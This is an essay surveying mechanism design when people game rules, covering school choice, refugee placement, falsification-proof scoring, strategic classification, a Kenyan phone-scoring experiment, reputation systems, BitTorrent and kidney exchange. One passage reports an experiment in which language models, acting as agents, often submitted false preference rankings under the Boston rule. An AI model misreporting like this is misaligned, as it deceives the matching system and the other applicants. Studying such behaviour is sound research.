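Seattle is harder to fit into this account. The city adopted deferred acceptance in 1999 but explained it so badly that the school board's president, after describing it in a deposition, asked whether that was "clear as mud". In 2007 a parent obtained the computer code and confirmed what the rule was. Two years later the city went back to the Boston rule. One school committee member suggested that the motive was to save on transport, since families who have to rank cautiously will choose schools near home. A district may therefore want the caution that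 the Boston rule produces. A parents' guide warned that many families would keep following the old advice to rank honestly and could now lose a place by doing so, and that the district would no longer know which programmes families really preferred.

### Limits that go beyond a headcount

If a school's only limit is its number of seats, an extra applicant can never help the others get in. The proof that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof relies on that assumption, which can fail when the school's limits are more complicated.

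*Priority Blockers* (Ehlers and Yenmez, 2026) studies the placement of refugee families in US localities. Its opening example is a locality in Los Angeles with room for three children and three adults. The applicants, in order of priority, are a couple, a family with three children and two adults, and a parent with one child. The large family doesn't fit alongside either of the others, but the couple and the parent with a child fit together. Under what the paper calls *greedy* choice, the locality goes down the priority order and takes every household that still fits. If the couple doesn't apply, the locality takes the large family and has no room for the parent and child. When the couple also applies, the large family no longer fits, so the parent and child get a place.

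The parent may be able to bring this about by lying. Suppose a second locality has room for one household, the couple prefers it to Los Angeles, and it ranks the parent above the couple. The parent wants only Los Angeles. If she lists only Los Angeles, the couple settles in the second locality and she gets nothing. If she adds the second locality to her list, she displaces the couple, who then apply to Los Angeles and displace the large family. Los Angeles now has room for the parent, so she goes there. The large family loses its place, and the place she turned down in the second locality stays empty. In other circumstances the same lie could leave her stuck in a place she didn't want.

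Ehlers and Yenmez prove that this problem is general. Greedy choice is safe from such lies in every market only if adding applicants never helps a rejected one and never reduces the number admitted. If either condition fails, adding a single school with one seat can create a market in which a family benefits from lying. In that market, no strategy-proof rule can do at least as well as greedy choice for every family. Stopping at the first household that doesn't fit respects the priority order strictly, but it can leave usable places empty, and for any limit other than a plain headcount, some priority order makes it manipulable too.

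One study tested how often families could gain by misreporting their preferences, using 2017 data on 329 families and 20 localities from HIAS, a US resettlement agency. The capacities and family sizes are real, but the preferences are simulated because nobody had recorded what the families wanted. In each of 400 simulated markets, a program tried some of the possible false lists for 20 poorly placed families. It found a lie that got a family a placement it preferred in 10 markets when the only limit was the total number of people, and in 16 when children, adults and seniors had separate limits. The true counts could be higher, since the program didn't try every family or every lie.

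An existing strategy-proof rule placed only 44.5% of the families under the three separate limits, while the greedy rule placed 90.6%. That is a very large loss of placements to accept for preventing lies that seem to be rare, although Ehlers and Yenmez caution that a better strategy-proof rule may exist. The greedy rule is also less than fair, since about 52% of families under it preferred a locality that had taken somebody with lower priority.

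When the only limit is the total number of people, a designer can make greedy choice strategy-proof by ranking families from smallest to largest. In simulations, this order placed 3.1% more families overall than ranking by predicted employment, but an average of 6.5 fewer families of five or more per market. It would also give a large household a reason to register as two small ones.

### Whether participants tell the truth

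A strategy-proof rule removes the reward for lying, but people may not realise this. Hoshino and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments in which 30% to 70% of participants ranked honestly under deferred acceptance. In two experiments with random serial dictatorship, where the best strategy looks obvious, 60% and 40% ranked honestly. Those who lie may lose a place they wanted, so a designer also has to explain the rule.

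Hoshino and colleagues then tested whether the rules work when language models submit the rankings on people's behalf. Each market had five proposing participants and five places. The researchers gave each model a preference list and told it everybody else's preferences, which made lies that would improve its match as easy as possible to find. They described the rules without naming them or saying whether honesty was the best strategy. The study covered five rules and two forms of free negotiation in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with five sets of preferences and 100 runs of each combination. The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

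Under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, the models were honest nearly all the time. Under the Boston rule they lied often, and those who did frequently got a better place. For the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison with human subjects, the results were:

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest people | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
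| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |

People reported their preferences more honestly under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which can reward lying, whereas the models were more honest under the rule that can't. When the models lied under the efficiency-adjusted rule, they often ended up worse off, so their lies were not always good strategy.

Top trading cycles didn't fit the pattern. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini's honesty rate under it was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the models failed to follow the more complicated procedures or overthought them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Honesty was also slightly lower in the job setting than in the school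 and nursery settings, although the underlying problem was identical.

Simpler questions might help with this. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes a version of deferred acceptance for language models that replaces the ranking with yes-or-no questions. A student who has top priority at a remaining school is asked whether it is her favourite among those left, and if she says yes, she gets the seat at once.

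The results of Hoshino and colleagues come from two models, since surpassed by newer ones, in tiny markets with fixed preferences. Some of the models' explanations named the rules and their best strategies, although the models had been given neither. Their truthful reporting may therefore come partly from training text about deferred acceptance, and it might not carry over to an unfamiliar rule or to a familiar one that limits applicants to a short list. An authority that expects applicants to use such models could test its own rule, with its own instructions and list limit, on several current models before adopting it.

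## Setting a score rule when scores can be falsified

Under deferred acceptance, student 3 won a seat at school B by ranking schools honestly but giving a false address. His gain from the false address depends on how sharply his chance of a seat rises with his score, which the designer controls.

In their 2026 paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta model an applicant with natural score *s* who can show a different score *t* at a cost *c*(*t*|*s*). Showing the natural score costs nothing. The rule gives anyone who shows *t* a place with probability *a*(*t*), and a place is worth 1 to everybody. An applicant who falsifies therefore gets *a*(*t*) − *c*(*t*|*s*) on average, and an honest one gets *a*(*s*). Nobody gains by falsifying if, for every pair of scores,

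$$a(t)-a(s)\le c(t\mid s).$$

A chance that rises gradually with the score can satisfy this condition, but a sharp cut-off breaks it, because someone just below the cut-off can go from no chance to certainty with almost no effort.

### A cut-off and a ramp

Suppose an authority can issue as many certificates as it likes. Natural scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A certificate is worth 1 to its holder, but its value to society is *s* − 0.5, where *s* is the holder's natural score, so the authority wants to certify only the upper half. Falsifying costs 2 per point, so raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.2.

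With a cut-off at 0.5, an applicant with a score *s* below it needs to spend 2(0.5 − *s*) to reach it. That is less than 1 for everyone except an applicant with a score of exactly 0, so everybody gets a certificate. The loss from certifying the lower half cancels out the social gain of 0.125 from certifying the upper half.

The authority could move the cut-off to 1. Applicants would then need to spend 2(1 − *s*), which is worth it only for those above 0.5. Certificates go to the half who deserve them, and the social value is 0.125, the most any rule can achieve. But nearly all of those people have to falsify their scores to qualify.

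Now suppose the chance of a certificate is zero up to a score of 0.25, rises by 2 per point from there, and reaches certainty at 0.75. Moving up this ramp from *s* to *t* raises the chance by 2(*t* − *s*), exactly what it costs, so nobody gains by falsifying. The social value is

$$\int_{0.25}^{0.75}2(s-0.25)(s-0.5)\,ds+\int_{0.75}^{1}(s-0.5)\,ds=0.0208+0.0938=0.1146.$$

| Rule | Who gets a certificate | Social value | Spent on falsifying | Applicants' net benefit |
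|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5 | Everyone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cut-off at 1 | The upper half | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ramp from 0.25 to 0.75 | Everyone above 0.75 and some between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1146 | 0 | 0.50 |

Of 1,000 applicants, the ramp certifies about 63 from the lower half and fails to certify about 63 from the upper half. The loss is small because they are all fairly close to the middle, where a mistake matters least. Applicants as a group do best under the cut-off at 0.5, but only because it certifies everyone.

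Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that no falsification-proof rule does better than this ramp. It is as steep as the cost of falsifying allows, and the applicants whose scores fall on it have an average social value of zero. Starting the ramp slightly lower, at 0.2, would reduce the social value to 0.1133. If the authority had certificates for only 30% of applicants, it would keep the same slope and move the ramp up to run from 0.45 to 0.95.

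### How steep to make the ramp

The ramp works only if the authority knows what falsifying costs. Suppose it believes the cost is 2 per point when the true cost is 1.8. Each point on the ramp is then worth slightly more than it costs, so everyone on the ramp falsifies up to 0.75, as do some people below it, down to a natural score of about 0.19. The social value falls to 0.078, and applicants spend 0.278 on falsifying, which is more than they spend under either cut-off.

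A flatter ramp protects against this. With a slope of 1.6, running from about 0.19 to 0.81, the social value is 0.109, and nobody falsifies their score, whether the true cost is 1.8 or 2. The authority gives up about 5% of the social value to guard against an error of up to 20% in its estimate of the cost. I would therefore set the slope well below the best estimate.

People also differ in their cost of falsifying and in how much they value the place. In slides on an earlier draft, Perez-Richet and Skreta note that the people with the lowest cost relative to that value determine the limit on the slope for everybody. If a certificate is worth 2 to some applicants, the slope has to fall to 1, and the social value drops to 0.083. An authority may prefer to let a few such people cheat, but then the model's guarantee no longer holds.

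A ramp also means a lottery, which rejected applicants may find hard to accept. Someone with a score of 0.45 has a 40% chance and someone with 0.55 has a 60% chance. If the draws are independent, there is a 16% chance that the lower scorer gets a certificate and the higher scorer does not. A public draw would at least show that no official chose the winner. If the benefit is money, the authority can avoid the lottery by paying people with higher scores a larger share of it.

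### When big lies cost little more than small ones

Falsification often has a high initial cost. A carmaker that has already written software to cheat an emissions test can lower its reported emissions a little further at almost no extra cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this increasing returns to falsification. Small lies are then expensive for their size, so the tempting ones are large, from well below the eligibility threshold to well above it. The best falsification-proof rule in this case is S-shaped. As the score rises, the chance of approval increases slowly at first, quickly near the threshold and slowly again towards certainty, so the rule is closer to a sharp cut-off.

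For example, suppose adding *x* points costs 3*x*/(1 + *x*). Adding half a point still costs 1, but adding a tenth costs 0.27 instead of 0.2. The best honest rule now yields a social value of 0.1166, up from 0.1146. As the cost gets closer to a fixed charge of 1 for any lie, the social value approaches the maximum of 0.125.

However, a fixed cost helps only if it is large. Borrowing a relative's address may cost a family about the same whether the address is slightly or much closer to the school. If that cost is 0.3 and the place is worth 1, then under the condition above, any two applicants who could fake each other's scores can differ by at most 0.3 in their chance of a place, which would make the rule close to a plain lottery.

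With decreasing returns, the first bit of falsification is the cheapest. Memorising answers to harder and harder test questions is an example, and a fine that grows with the size of the lie can have the same effect. The best honest rule is then a straight ramp, whose slope equals the cost of the very first bit. If the cost is the square of the distance between the two scores, that slope is zero. No falsification-proof rule can then use the score at all, and the designer has to serve everybody or nobody. (A designer with limited places would have to hold a plain lottery.)

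### Letting some people falsify

The cut-off at 1 gave certificates to exactly the right people because falsifying was worthwhile only for those who deserved one. Perez-Richet and Skreta showed in 2022 that, with increasing returns, the rule that allocates places best always relies on some falsification. Their *Score-based mechanisms* goes further by allowing rules that ask applicants to submit falsified scores. It calls falsification "productive" when it improves decisions. This kind of falsification works like an ordeal, such as a long queue that only people with a strong claim are willing to join.

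The argument holds only if deserving applicants can reach the top at lower cost. In the certificate example they can, because they start closer. But if falsifying costs only 1 per point for the lower half, perhaps because they are richer and the score measures need, then everybody gets a certificate when the cut-off is 1. The social value is zero, and applicants spend 0.625 on falsifying. The Danish address changes, which mostly helped better-off families, look more like this case.

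Even when falsification sorts people correctly, falsifying uses up part of the benefit to those selected. An applicant with a natural score of 0.6 has a net benefit of 0.2 under the cut-off at 1 and 0.7 on the ramp. In this example, requiring honesty reduces social value by 8.3% and doubles the applicants' total benefit. Perez-Richet and Skreta calculate the same trade-off for two families of falsification costs with increasing returns. At the most favourable point in one family, requiring honesty reduces social value by 6.25% and raises applicants' welfare by 144%. In the other, the figures are 4.4% and 209%. The gain to applicants also exceeds the loss of social value at every other level of gaming ability they plot, though often by less.

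They also give a condition under which honesty is the best policy overall. Let ζ be the weight the designer puts on applicants' welfare, and ξ the weight on the wider damage from falsification, measured by what people spend on it. Let σ(*x*) be the natural score at which giving somebody a place has a social value of *x*. When falsification has increasing returns and the cost of understating a score is well behaved, an honest rule is optimal if

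$$c\big(\sigma(\xi)\mid\sigma(-\zeta)\big)\ge 1.$$

Suppose giving one applicant a place would reduce social value by ζ, and giving another a place would increase it by ξ. Honesty is optimal if falsifying the first applicant's score to match the second's costs at least as much as a place is worth. This condition is easier to meet when social value rises slowly with the score, because the two scores are then further apart.

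The theorem also covers constant returns, as in the certificate example, where the condition becomes ξ + ζ ≥ 0.5. If the designer counts each unit spent on falsifying as half a unit of wider damage and gives applicants' welfare no extra weight, the ramp from 0.25 to 0.75 is the best rule of any kind. If the whole 0.5 is on applicants' welfare, the result is less interesting, because every certificate is worth giving and nobody needs to falsify. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A combined weight of just over 0.04 is enough to make the ramp better than the cut-off at 1, though some other rule that allows falsification might still beat both.

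### Strategic classification and unequal burdens

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name *strategic classification*. A designer announces a classifier, a rule that accepts some people and rejects others, knowing that people will then alter their data at a cost. An early paper by Hardt and colleagues (2016), summarised in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), examined how gaming can make classifiers less accurate. They showed that finding a nearly optimal classifier is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time, but they found an efficient algorithm for certain kinds of cost function.

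In the certificate example, a designer who cared only about accuracy would choose a cut-off of 1, which classifies everyone correctly but ignores the 0.25 that people spend on falsifying. Milli and colleagues (2019), whom Perez-Richet and Skreta cite, show that the best classifiers under gaming can impose significant costs of this kind, and argue that these fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

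Suppose a second group has the same natural scores, but falsifying costs its members 4 per point because they have less money or fewer contacts. With the cut-off at 1, only those with natural scores above 0.75 will reach it, so half of the deserving people in this group get no certificate, while all the deserving people in the first group get one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 would fix this for the second group but would also let in everyone in the first group with a natural score above 0.25, so no single cut-off classifies both groups correctly.

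The ramp from 0.25 to 0.75 gives people with the same natural score the same chance, whichever group they belong to, and nobody in either group has a reason to falsify. The second group would stay honest on a steeper, more accurate ramp, but the shared ramp has to be shallower because the first group can falsify more easily. If the designer can observe which group each person belongs to and nobody can fake membership, each group can have its own ramp. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's simulations with scarce places, the optimal rules shift places away from a group as it gets better at gaming, which benefits the other group. An authority may not be legally or politically able to treat groups differently.

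### Effort that improves what the score measures

So far, everything people do to raise their scores has been wasteful, but a student may raise an exam mark by learning the subject. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) in connection with rules that use only features that cause the outcome of interest. People may respond to such rules in desirable ways, as the student does. The number of phone calls a person makes, by contrast, may predict income, but making more calls to raise a score does not make the caller richer.

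Whether a score rule encourages study or cheating depends partly on which is easier. Suppose study raises a natural score at a cost of 1.5 per point and cheating still costs 2. On the ramp with slope 2, students gain by studying but not by cheating, and many would study until they reached 0.75. If study costs 3 per point, nobody studies on that ramp. Making it steeper wouldn't help, because students would start to cheat before it was steep enough to make them study. The designer would do better to make cheating harder first, for example by supervising the exam, and then make the ramp steeper.

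The same measure can reward both kinds of effort. Memorising past papers may raise a mark without teaching the student much, so even a supervised exam can be gamed. A designer could check for this by giving some students a different test of the same knowledge and seeing whether those who improved on the first test also do better on the second.

### Giving less weight to what people can easily change

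Many scores add up several features, some easier to alter than others. Björkegren and colleagues study linear rules. With a single feature *x*, the decision is α + β*x*, where β is the feature's weight. They assume that altering the feature by *d* reduces a person's utility by *c*·*d*²/2, where *c* varies between people. A person's best response is therefore to alter it by β/*c*.

These costs rise with the square of the change, so no rule that gives the feature any weight is falsification-proof. The designer has to expect some gaming and choose the weight accordingly. If everybody had the same *c*, they would all change the feature by the same amount, and the designer could subtract it through α. But people differ in ways the designer cannot see. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed that such differences "muddle" the information in a measure, because a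 high value may belong to a deserving person or to a skilled gamer.

Suppose the natural value of *x* is exactly what the designer wants to know, with a variance of 1. For half of the people 1/*c* is 0.5, for the other half it is 2.5, and this has nothing to do with *x*. Once α has removed the average effect of gaming, the mean squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. Full weight would give no error if nobody gamed the feature, but here it gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the feature. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

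A designer could instead keep refitting the rule to the latest data. In this example, the weight would settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. That weight is slightly too high because each refit treats people's current behaviour as fixed, when a lower weight would reduce gaming. Refitting can fail much more badly. In a simulation with three features by Björkegren and colleagues, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once people responded. After a thousand rounds of refitting, the error was still alternating between about 1,100 and 8,400, whereas a rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of about 7. They chose the numbers to show how much damage gaming can do, so the example doesn't show how common such failures are.

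Removing every feature that people can alter is simpler, but it discards information, which made the predictions worse in some of their other simulations. A designer may also have reason to give a feature more weight because people game it. If the people the designer wants to select can alter the feature most easily, gaming helps to identify them, as it did with the cut-off at 1.

### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

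Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Many Kenyan lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and people have learned to game the scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to a score.

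Each week, the app gave participants a randomly assigned challenge. In control weeks, their pay did not depend on how they used their phones. In other weeks, they were paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Their estimates imply that sending ten extra texts in a week cost a typical participant about 2 cents in money and effort, and making ten extra calls cost about 24 cents. People in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth.

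In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as high income or high intelligence. The researchers compared two kinds of rule, each with at most three features. The first came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear formula and drops weak predictors. The second also accounted for estimates of how hard each feature was to manipulate. For income, the LASSO rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added a little for each text received. The second rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which were harder to alter.

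Some participants saw only the goal. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual characteristic, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

| | LASSO rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
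| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the adjusted rule reduced the error by 11%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). When the formula was hidden, the difference was small and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.089). For income alone, the errors under disclosure were $3.68 and $3.48, but with only 90 and 74 weekly observations, the comparison is too imprecise to show a difference (*p* = 0.495). Compared with a hidden LASSO rule, a disclosed LASSO rule raised the error by 23% and a disclosed adjusted rule raised it by 9.3%.

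This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can help, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and measured how people responded. But their model predicted the adjusted rule's error much better than LASSO's. It overestimated LASSO's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78, so the benefit of the adjustment was about $0.51 instead of the expected $3.76. The phone data were also weak predictors, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Payments rose smoothly with the score, whereas a lender usually approves or refuses a loan at a threshold, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform with a cut-off.

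Few authorities could run months of experiments before setting a score, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations in the 2026 appendix to their *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a rule based on the guesses still reduced the error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, while a rule based on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For intelligence, using the guesses made practically no difference, but even the measured costs reduced the error by only about a cent.

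## Rewarding past contribution without rewarding its appearance

Under *direct reciprocity*, people return what a particular partner gave them. Under *indirect reciprocity*, they help those with a good record, even if somebody else received the earlier help. Both rely on a record of past contributions, which people can falsify by doing something that only looks like a contribution.

Direct and indirect reciprocity need different measurements. Direct reciprocity requires only a memory of one's own dealings, but the partners have to meet often enough for the favour to be returned. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains that indirect reciprocity can work after a single encounter if news of it reliably reaches the people who later deal with either party. Those people did not see the encounter, so their decisions depend heavily on what the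 record contains.

### Recording why somebody refused

The simplest record is *image scoring*, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998. A person gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal. Suppose Dan refuses to help Cara, who has a good record. Ben then refuses to help Dan. The system depends on such refusals, but Ben loses a point as well. Ann sees Ben's lower score and refuses him, so she loses a point too. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious, and eventually everybody refuses everybody.

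Ben could protect his score by helping Dan, but then Dan faces no consequence for having refused Cara. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), image scoring is unstable for this reason. People who help everyone can spread through the population, and defectors then exploit them.

Later rules also take the recipient's record into account. The table shows the donor's record after each kind of act.

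| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Conditional assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone with a good record | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone with a good record | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone with a bad record | Good | Good | Bad | Unchanged |
| Refuses someone with a bad record | Bad | Good | Good | Unchanged |

Under all three later rules, Ben keeps his good record. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging people and a rule for deciding whom to help. They found eight, called the *leading eight*, under which cooperation survives the arrival of people who behave in any other way. Under all eight, a person in good standing who refuses to help someone in bad standing stays in good standing. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that, in a limiting case, all eight can sustain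 cooperation when people give the future a weight above *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the donor loses by helping and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the donor loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the weight has to exceed a third.

Simple standing has a weakness in its bottom row. Dan can restore his good record by refusing someone else with a bad record, without giving anything up or helping anyone. This matters little in models where people meet at random and most of them are in good standing, but it matters more in a network where Dan can choose whom to deal with. Conditional assessment prevents this by keeping Dan's record bad until he helps someone in good standing.

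A designer can test any credit by finding the easiest act that earns it and asking whether that act benefits anyone else. If it doesn't, the credit rewards the appearance of a contribution.

The later rules also need more information. Suppose ten neighbours keep separate records and two of them missed Dan's refusal of Cara. When Ben refuses Dan, those two think Ben has turned away a deserving person and mark him down. They then refuse Ben, the other eight mark them down for it, and the disagreement spreads. A shared record would prevent this but needs someone trustworthy to keep it. Image scoring avoids the problem because observers only have to see what the donor did. In simulations in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017), where people sat in a ring and dealt with only a few neighbours, image scoring could produce more cooperation than the other rules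 tested.

### BitTorrent and the value of giving just enough

BitTorrent, a program for sharing large files, relies on direct reciprocity. Each user's computer, or *peer*, downloads pieces of a file from others and uploads the pieces it already has. Every ten seconds it allocates its upload slots, mostly to the peers that have recently sent it data fastest. It divides its upload capacity equally among the slots. The standard version also gives two slots to random peers, which lets newcomers start and helps the uploading peer find better partners.

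A peer therefore has to outbid somebody to get a slot, but gains nothing by outbidding them by more. In a model by Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, a partner with *n* slots to award replies unless *n* other peers all send faster. If a share *S* of peers send more slowly than you do, the chance of a reply is

$$1-(1-S)^n.$$

A peer gets most of the reward by not being among the slowest. With four slots, a peer faster than 20% of the others gets a reply 59% of the time. A peer at the median gets one 94% of the time, and a peer faster than 90% of the others almost always does.

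Piatek and colleagues measured the connections of about 300,000 BitTorrent addresses over two days in April 2006. At the speeds they found, a peer that sent a partner about 14 KB/s was practically guaranteed to receive data in return. The standard program would split a peer's upload capacity of 300 KB/s among thirteen partners, giving each about 23 KB/s, so more than a third of the data it sent brought nothing in return.

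The researchers then built BitTyrant, a modified program that tries to send each partner the least that will still get data back. It estimates the upload rate each partner requires and the download rate that partner will provide. It serves partners with the highest ratio of download to upload first, continuing until its upload capacity runs out. If a partner sends nothing back, BitTyrant raises its upload rate to that partner by 20%. After three rounds in which the partner sends data back, it lowers the rate by 10%.

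Suppose a peer can upload 33 KB/s. Partner X will return 20 KB/s if it receives at least 10, Y will return 12 if it receives at least 8, and Z will return 15 if it receives at least 15. An equal split sends 11 to each, which is enough for X and Y but not Z, and brings in 32 KB/s. BitTyrant sends them 10, 8 and 15, and gets 47 KB/s for the same total upload.

In 114 real groups of file-sharers, BitTyrant and an ordinary program started the same downloads at the same time with the same upload limit. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter were at least twice as fast. BitTyrant made little difference in 12 groups, perhaps because too few peers had pieces to share.

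When all 350 machines in a test network used BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity, downloads got faster because fast peers used more of their upload capacity early on. When fast peers instead withheld upload capacity beyond the point where it helped them, the average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds, and a peer with 100 KB/s of capacity took 190 seconds instead of 108. BitTorrent had worked well largely because fast users gave away more than the rule rewarded, and most users had never tried to change that.

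Levin and colleagues replied in 2008 with a proportional-share rule, under which a peer divides its capacity in proportion to what each partner sent. If a partner has capacity *U* and receives *R* in total from everyone else, a peer that sends it *x* gets

$$U\,\frac{x}{x+R}.$$

With *U* = 100 and *R* = 80, sending 20 returns 20, and sending 10 returns 11.1. BitTyrant has no threshold to search for, because any reduction in what it sends reduces what it gets back. Splitting the 10 between two false identities still returns 11.1 in total. A user can gain slightly by spreading uploads across partners, since sending 10 to each of two such partners returns 22.2, compared with 20 for sending it all to one. A newcomer with nothing to send gets nothing, so someone has to keep giving a little away. Slow users, who are the majority, benefit from the surplus that fast users give away under the old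 rule, so they have little reason to want a fairer one.

Some peers cheat without sending any useful data. Early versions of BitTorrent let users who already had the whole file favour the fastest downloaders, so a peer could appear fast and attract data by announcing pieces it didn't have. Later versions chose recipients at random. Researchers also found that peers could get data in return for sending garbage. Each file comes with digital fingerprints of its pieces, so a program can refuse credit until it has received a complete piece that matches its fingerprint.

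### Credits for kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor who is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 800 people a year received transplants this way in the United States. On the largest US platform, about 90% of transplants came from chains. A chain starts when a donor with no patient of their own gives to the first pair's patient. That pair's donor then gives to the next pair's patient, and so on. The rest came from cycles, usually of at most three pairs, in which the last pair's donor gives to the first pair's patient. Hospitals can submit their pairs to a national platform or arrange swaps among their own.

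Suppose hospital A has two patient-donor pairs, A1 and A2, that can swap with each other. Hospital B has two pairs, B1 and B2, that can't. If A submits its pairs, the platform can arrange a three-way cycle in which A1's donor gives to B1's patient, B1's donor gives to B2's patient, and B2's donor gives to A1's patient.

| | Transplants for A | Transplants for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pairs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
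| A submits its pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Using the platform lets one more patient get a transplant overall, but one fewer of hospital A's own patients gets one. Without lying to anyone, a hospital that wants the best for its own patients will withhold the pairs from the platform.

A credit can make up the loss. Suppose the platform awards one point for each pair submitted and deducts one for each transplant received. A submits two pairs and receives one transplant, so it is one point ahead. Later, when the platform can choose between two equally large sets of transplants, it uses that point to pick the set that includes A2's patient. A then gets two transplants, the same number as if it had kept its pairs, but A2's patient has had to wait, so A may still prefer to keep them.

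Agarwal and colleagues argue that credit should instead follow the *marginal product* of a submission, the expected number of extra transplants it makes possible. In the example, the platform can arrange three transplants with A's pairs and none without them. A should therefore earn three points and has used one, so under this rule A does better by submitting its pairs than by keeping them. B's pairs raise the total from two to three, so B earns one point but has used two and owes one.

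Here the two hospitals earn four points between them for only three transplants because, with so few pairs, one transplant depends on both hospitals and is counted twice. In a large pool, where doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the number of transplants, the marginal products of all the pairs add up to about the number of transplants. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the reward that maximizes hospitals' welfare is the marginal product plus a small adjustment.

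A hospital could easily game a flat credit of one point per pair by submitting ten pairs that hardly anyone can match and keeping its easy pairs for itself. Those ten pairs might lead to no transplants, but the ten points they earned would still move the hospital's other patients ahead of those from hospitals that had submitted useful pairs. Agarwal and colleagues point to a 2015 proposal by Hajaj and colleagues that rewards hospitals for the number of pairs they submit, regardless of type.

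Under marginal-product credit, a pair that nobody can match earns almost nothing. A pair whose donor has blood type O can earn a lot, because that blood type is compatible with every recipient's. A hospital might then list a donor who is likely to withdraw, just to earn the points. The platform could award points only after the donor gives a kidney, but a hospital would then lose credit when a match failed for reasons it couldn't control.

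National platforms already reward hospitals in a way, since submitting a pair gives its patient a chance of a match. But that chance can be far out of proportion to what the pair contributes. Agarwal and colleagues found that 62% of kidney-exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital, and that these swaps often gave easy-to-match patients kidneys from easy-to-match donors. On a larger platform, such a donor could have helped a patient who was harder to match. The researchers estimate that fixing the market's failures would produce 240 to 500 more transplants a year, an increase of 30% to 63%.

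Better credits would probably achieve only part of this. Hospitals bear most of the cost of taking part in a national platform but get only some of the benefit, and many don't take part at all. The researchers could estimate what each kind of pair was worth to the platform, but they couldn't tell from their data how many more pairs hospitals would submit for a larger reward. Under all but their most extreme assumptions, poor rewards caused a smaller loss than the large number of small, separate exchanges. They therefore recommend combining better credits with either subsidies or a requirement to participate.

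### When people trade praise

Indirect reciprocity depends on people reporting what happened, and people may trade favourable reports or punish unfavourable ones. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. Buyers bore the main risk because they paid before the seller sent the goods.

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. When buyer and seller both complained, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Shared unhappiness with a bad transaction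 would not by itself make the order matter so much.

Fear of retaliation kept complaints out of the record, even though retaliation itself looked rare, with mutual complaints making up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, while buyers in a US sample gave only 1.4% of transactions a rating below positive. The estimate depends on assumptions about buyers who left no rating, but the gap is large. A seller's perfect record could therefore mean that buyers were satisfied or that they were afraid to complain.

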